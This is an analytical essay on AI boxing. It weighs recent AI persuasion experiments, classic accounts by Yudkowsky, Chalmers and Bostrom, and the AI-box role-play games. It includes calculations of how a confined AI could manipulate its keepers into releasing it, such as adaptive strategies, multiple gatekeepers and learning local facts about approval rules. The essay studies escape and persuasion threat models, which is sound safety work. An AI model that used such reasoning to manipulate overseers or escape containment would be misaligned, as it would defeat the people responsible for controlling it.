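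The AI's main advantage was the amount of text it could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). If the lead had come from a deeper understanding of each listener, some of it should have remained under those limits.

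The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might have a small effect of its own, that a long list might make a case look strong, or that more claims might make each listener more likely to hear an argument that suits them. The last of these would be the same strategy as sending all three messages, except that the AI makes dozens of claims in a single conversation.

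In the fourth experiment, people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7. The researchers had told the AI to give everyone concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This is the best evidence for CstineSublime's reply, because the AI beat experienced fundraisers by using the same general strategy with everyone. However, it could still adjust its wording to what each person said, and the canvassers might have done better in person or by phone.

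Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers again questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Fading would protect an institution that makes decisions slowly, but it would help little where a single act is enough, as with the people who gave away their bonus in the first ten minutes.

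### What the sceptics predicted

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. They believe that persuasion has a high irreducible error and that trained people are already close to the limit. They also criticised earlier tests of AI persuasion because participants had little or nothing to lose. In some tests, participants only said whether they believed a claim, and in others they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion from AI.

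The 2026 results weaken the reason for this prediction more than the prediction itself. The AI did much better than trained people at changing policy opinions and raising small donations, so people were evidently not close to the limit at either. But £1 is an even smaller sacrifice than £20, and giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests. The experiments also didn't include teams. The AI's lead depended so much on volume that several people working together with prepared text might have closed it. The researchers had disabled pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction must allow somewhat for minor human limitations such as impatience, and slow typing may be another. That allowance would matter when comparing AI with human persuaders, but a keeper would face the AI at full speed.

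The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important tasks. More computing power makes a better chess program because the rules are simple and the whole position is visible. By contrast, a lot of economically valuable knowledge exists only in the minds and private records of millions of people and organisations. Lee adds that turning a clever idea into a working invention takes a great deal of human help, and that people will want to know what they are helping with and why.

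Lee was writing mainly about technology and economic power, but his argument also applies to persuasion. In the experiments, the AI didn't need private knowledge because public facts, such as what a donation to Save the Children pays for, were persuasive enough. But the facts that would persuade a particular keeper might be private, such as what the keeper has promised, whom they answer to, or which colleague they have stopped trusting, and general knowledge substitutes less well for these.

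Influence often depends on relationships too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. An AI that can out-argue a champion debater might therefore still have less influence on its keeper than a trusted colleague does. An AI that talks with the same keeper every day for months might gain some of that trust, but by then it would have had more than a few conversations.

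Disagreement alone gave participants little protection against persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, people who disagreed with the model at the start moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone. In 2026, 48% of those who began opposed to the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But none of these people had a duty to resist. Someone who changes their mind about a tax or gives up 21 pence has broken no promise and put nobody in danger. A keeper with orders never to open the box could change their opinion about the AI by 13 points and still refuse to open it.

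The experiments also gave every persuader a willing listener and let it keep making weak arguments without penalty. Knowledge of the individual is least useful under those conditions. People guarding an AI who expect manipulation may stop listening at the first suspicious argument. An accurate model of the person would then be much more useful to the AI, but it would have less opportunity to build one.

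## What does the limit change for an AI confined to conversation?

The conclusion of the reconstructed argument was that accounts of boxed AI are weaker wherever they assume the AI can accurately predict the person it is talking to. Accounts that rely only on general skill with people are therefore unaffected. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers did much to shape the usual picture of boxed AI. None of them states that the AI must accurately predict one particular person, but some of their conclusions are hard to support without that assumption.

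### What the standard accounts assume

Yudkowsky imagines someone proposing to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers. He answers that a transhuman mind, meaning one well above human level, could "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The only reason he gives is that such a mind thinks faster and better than a human. This is a claim about general skill, so it would be true whether the AI understood its keeper perfectly or was just an extraordinarily good arguer. "Take over" does suggest detailed control of a person, which would take detailed knowledge, but in the scenario the AI needs the keeper to make only one decision.

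Chalmers discussed what he called a leakproof singularity, in which humans create advanced AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of one of his talks, the AI would receive no outside input. Humans could watch it, but it must not be able to see their reactions, which it could use to manipulate them.

In a paper the following year, Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that had no effect on anyone would be useless, and observing an AI already lets information out. If an AI far above human level could also talk with people, he expected it to reverse-engineer human psychology, work out which messages were likely to get it released, and leave if it wanted to.

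Most of this requires only knowledge of people in general, and "likely" requires only good odds. The certainty at the end requires more, because a message that works on most people may fail on an unusual keeper. To be sure of release, the AI would need either to know this keeper well or to have many chances to try again. Chalmers also took lack of data seriously as an obstacle. He advised people to avoid talking to such systems and to withhold information about humans, including hints in the design of the systems' world. He thought this might hold early systems for a while, but not one far beyond human intelligence.

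In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six "superpowers" an AI might have. One is social manipulation, which covers psychological modelling as well as persuasion, and he gives the example of a boxed AI that persuades its gatekeepers to release it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes these powers as relative to other agents nearby. An AI that was much better than humans at influencing people could therefore have the social manipulation superpower even if it predicted individuals badly.

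Bostrom suggests limiting a boxed AI to plain text, or even to yes-or-no answers, as an extra precaution. This restricts what the AI can send, but sample complexity depends on what it receives. A keeper who types long, personal messages to an AI that can answer only yes or no still gives it plenty of data.

He also doubts that withholding data would make a superintelligence safe because, as *Superintelligence 13* summarises the point, a strong AI may infer much from little. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has only a store of facts about peptide chemistry might work out the state of human science, what instruments chemists use, and something about the brains and societies that produced the research. These inferences are all about humanity in general, and the same facts would not reveal whether the keeper on the night shift is stubborn.

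### The AI-box experiment

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes two role-played games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper was Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Both doubted that anything an AI could say would persuade them to let it out. Yudkowsky promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box for the whole conversation, but both let him out.

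The players had agreed on only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol, which he says he had already been following:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, including by refusing to listen to reason or dropping out of character.
- The player acting as the AI may lie and use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
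- Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts.
- One gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI, and can't consult real friends or a committee.
- The AI player decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper pretends to run on the AI.
- Neither player ever reveals more than the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky's rules require the gatekeeper to release the AI deliberately, which can make the game harder to win than a real escape would be. In a discussion of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the player describes spending a long time on the details of an imaginary technology, which the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers then approved. The player thought that in real life this would have been much the same as letting the AI out, but it didn't count under the rules.

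Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. In total, he won three of his five games as the AI.

Other people have repeated the experiment. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* says that Justin Corwin often won as the AI, but not always. Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another win for the AI. There seems to be no complete tally, and people may be more likely to write about a surprising release than about two hours of refusals.

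Yudkowsky has not published his transcripts. He expected readers who saw how a gatekeeper lost to decide they would have done better. His only hint is that he used no especially clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

### What a few games can show

When a mailing list member called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it would prove, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that people kept saying they couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them against their will, and the experiment was meant to show that they were wrong.

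One defender on LessWrong describes the AI-box experiment as an existence proof. If a human player talks someone into opening the box even once, that refutes the claim that boxing is easy because no amount of social skill could persuade a person to open it. A superintelligence would presumably have at least as much social skill as the human player.

A critic replied that an existence proof still has to test the relevant situation. If an experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether an imaginary AI got out, the AI would sometimes escape, but we would learn nothing about real boxes. One can object to such an experiment without having an opinion on how secure boxes are. The critic's main complaint was that the gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation, so a player might win by wearing the gatekeeper out. A real gatekeeper could walk away, and would probably also train on transcripts of earlier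 attempts. Without transcripts of the games, nobody can check whether such differences decided the outcomes.

If the reports are honest, the defence succeeds against the claim that Yudkowsky set out to refute, because at least two people who doubted that anything could persuade them changed their minds within a few hours. But the objection holds against any attempt to estimate how often real gatekeepers would give in, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers volunteered, so his five games were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Releasing the AI cost the first two gatekeepers only $10 and $20, and although the later games apparently had thousands of dollars at stake, no release put anybody in danger.

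The people who won these games as the AI presumably had only a human's ability to predict what a gatekeeper would type next. If their wins were genuine, a persuader can sometimes succeed within a few hours without any superhuman ability to predict people. But being human, these players knew from their own experience what moves people, and Yudkowsky already knew what his first two opponents thought about boxing.

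Russell and McFadzean also failed to predict that they would release the AI, although each had a lifetime of data about his own behaviour. This supports Wyeth's suspicion that people are hard to predict, at least in a situation they have never faced. But being hard to predict did not stop either man from releasing the AI.

### A script and a strategy

Suppose an AI writes its whole side of a conversation in advance. The plan has 20 steps, and each works only if the keeper replies as expected. If the AI predicts each reply correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole script holds with probability

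0.9²⁰ = 12%.

For the script to hold half the time, the AI would have to predict each reply with 96.6% accuracy. For it to hold nine times in ten, the AI would need 99.5% accuracy. These figures are for predicting the general kind of reply, such as agreement or a change of subject, not its exact words.

To prepare for every possibility instead, the AI would have to plan for about 3.5 billion conversations (3²⁰), even if the keeper gave only 20 replies and had just three relevantly different options for each.

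An AI that adjusts its strategy after each reply needs only a useful guess about the next step. If a wrong guess only uses up a turn, worse prediction makes the conversation longer but doesn't stop the AI. An AI that is right 90% of the time would need about 22 turns on average to complete 20 steps, and one that is right half the time would need 40.

Mistakes may do more harm than that, because they can lead the keeper to end the conversation. Let p be the chance that a guess is right and c the chance that a wrong one ends the conversation. The AI keeps trying each step until it either succeeds or loses the keeper, so its chance of completing all 20 is

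(p / (p + (1 − p)c))²⁰.

| Chance that a mistake ends the conversation | Completes 20 steps, if right 90% of the time | Completes 20 steps, if right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 15% |
| 50% | 34% | 0.03% |
| 100% | 12% | 0.0001% |

The strategy is no better than the script if any mistake ends the attempt, but if mistakes are harmless, accuracy affects only how long the AI takes. Wyeth's limit therefore matters more with a suspicious keeper than with a patient one, and the rules of the AI-box experiment require the keeper to be patient for at least two hours.

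The calculation assumes that a sequence of 20 successful steps exists. For some keepers there may be none, and then neither prediction nor adjustment would help. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the AI's errors were instead concentrated on keepers it had misjudged from the start, a script could hold more than 12% of the time. It still couldn't hold more than 90% of the time, because the first prediction alone fails in one case out of ten.

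### Which stories lose force

The sample-complexity argument weakens stories in which the AI foresees an entire conversation. In one familiar version, the AI makes a harmless remark on the first day so that the keeper will do something specific on the third. The AI would have to predict the keeper's replies, what the keeper thought about overnight, whom they spoke to and what those people said. It would have little or no data about most of this, and it couldn't correct its mistakes until the keeper came back.

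The argument also counts against stories in which the AI finds the perfect sentence for a stranger on the first try. Before the stranger has typed anything, the AI can only choose the sentence that works best on people of that kind. That might be enough, but the chance of success depends on how often the sentence works on such people.

An AI under Chalmers's conditions would be at an even greater disadvantage, because it couldn't see how its observers reacted. Bostrom thought that an isolated AI might still choose its behaviour to influence whoever was watching. But without feedback, it would have to plan that behaviour in advance for observers it knew nothing about. Chalmers's rule against showing the AI human reactions therefore keeps information from it and also prevents it from adjusting.

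Other escape stories don't require the AI to know the individual. Chalmers suggested that an AI could describe what it would do in the outside world, such as curing diseases and ending poverty, which almost everyone wants. If the AI has already produced a working cure, its owners may release the AI because they want more, even if it hasn't predicted anybody's behaviour in detail.

A low success rate with each person may also be enough if the AI talks to many people, each of whom can release it. If each of 20 gatekeepers has an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring all of them to agree makes release less likely than with a single gatekeeper. Yudkowsky lists committees of gatekeepers as a possible variant of the game, but his standard rules exclude them. A LessWrong commenter suggested adding a gatekeeper who reads the transcripts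 without the AI knowing they exist, so the AI would have no data about one of the people it had to convince.

The argument also doesn't apply to escape through faults in software or hardware. Bostrom lists hacking as a separate superpower, and a limit on what an AI can learn about people doesn't make computers more secure.

### Learning about the world through the keeper

Most of the 117,000 bits in the earlier example of five conversations were not about the speaker. Many would be about the world, and these could be more useful to the AI than anything it learns about the keeper's character.

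An AI may already know more than the keeper about general facts, such as the laws of physics, how hospitals are run, and what most employers forbid.

Local facts are different, because they could easily have been otherwise. Whether a second person must approve the AI's release is at most 1 bit of information, but an AI with no evidence can only guess, however intelligent it is. The keeper could tell it the answer in one honest sentence, whereas estimating a character trait such as caution takes many observations in different situations. Learning such a fact therefore depends on whether the keeper knows it and will state it truthfully, not on the length of the conversation.

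The AI may also learn things that the keeper doesn't know. Someone who describes a rash might reveal an illness they have never heard of. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the description already contained the evidence, even though the keeper couldn't interpret it. Greater intelligence helps most in cases like this, where the AI already has the data it needs.

Some unknown facts can be found only by experiment. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that a superintelligence's advantage in developing technology may depend on its access to laboratory equipment. A boxed AI would have to ask its keepers to run the experiments. An experiment might take a year even if a keeper could type the result in a second. For example, a measurement that decides between 1,000 equally likely theories gives about 10 bits of information, as much as a three-digit number.

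So a boxed AI could learn a great deal about the world from its keeper and still predict the keeper's behaviour badly. The limit is stricter for people it only hears about. If the keeper mentions a director who has the final say, the AI can't question that person and must rely on a few remarks from the keeper, who may dislike the director.

### An AI that has already read about people

The classic accounts often start with an AI that has had little contact with humanity. Chalmers's ideal was a system with no outside input, and the humans in "That Alien Message" had to work out the psychology of an unknown species from pictures. For an AI like that, sample complexity would limit what it could learn about people in general, as well as about a particular keeper. It might not know that people keep promises or feel guilty, and it would have to learn this from the same few conversations.

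Today's language models are trained on trillions of words of human writing, so they violate Chalmers's condition before any conversation starts. He warned that an AI far above human level could model much of our psychology if it had access to human texts. Such an AI would only have to learn how its keeper differs from the average person, as in the earlier example about caution.

Wyeth's limit therefore constrains a system trained on human writing much less than it constrains the sealed AI of the classic accounts. But if the keeper has published nothing, the system still has to learn how they differ from other people from the conversation itself.

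The public web also includes Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box experiment and many discussions of it, so training data taken from the web may well include them. That data is unlikely to include the conversations that persuaded Russell and McFadzean, because the players kept them secret.
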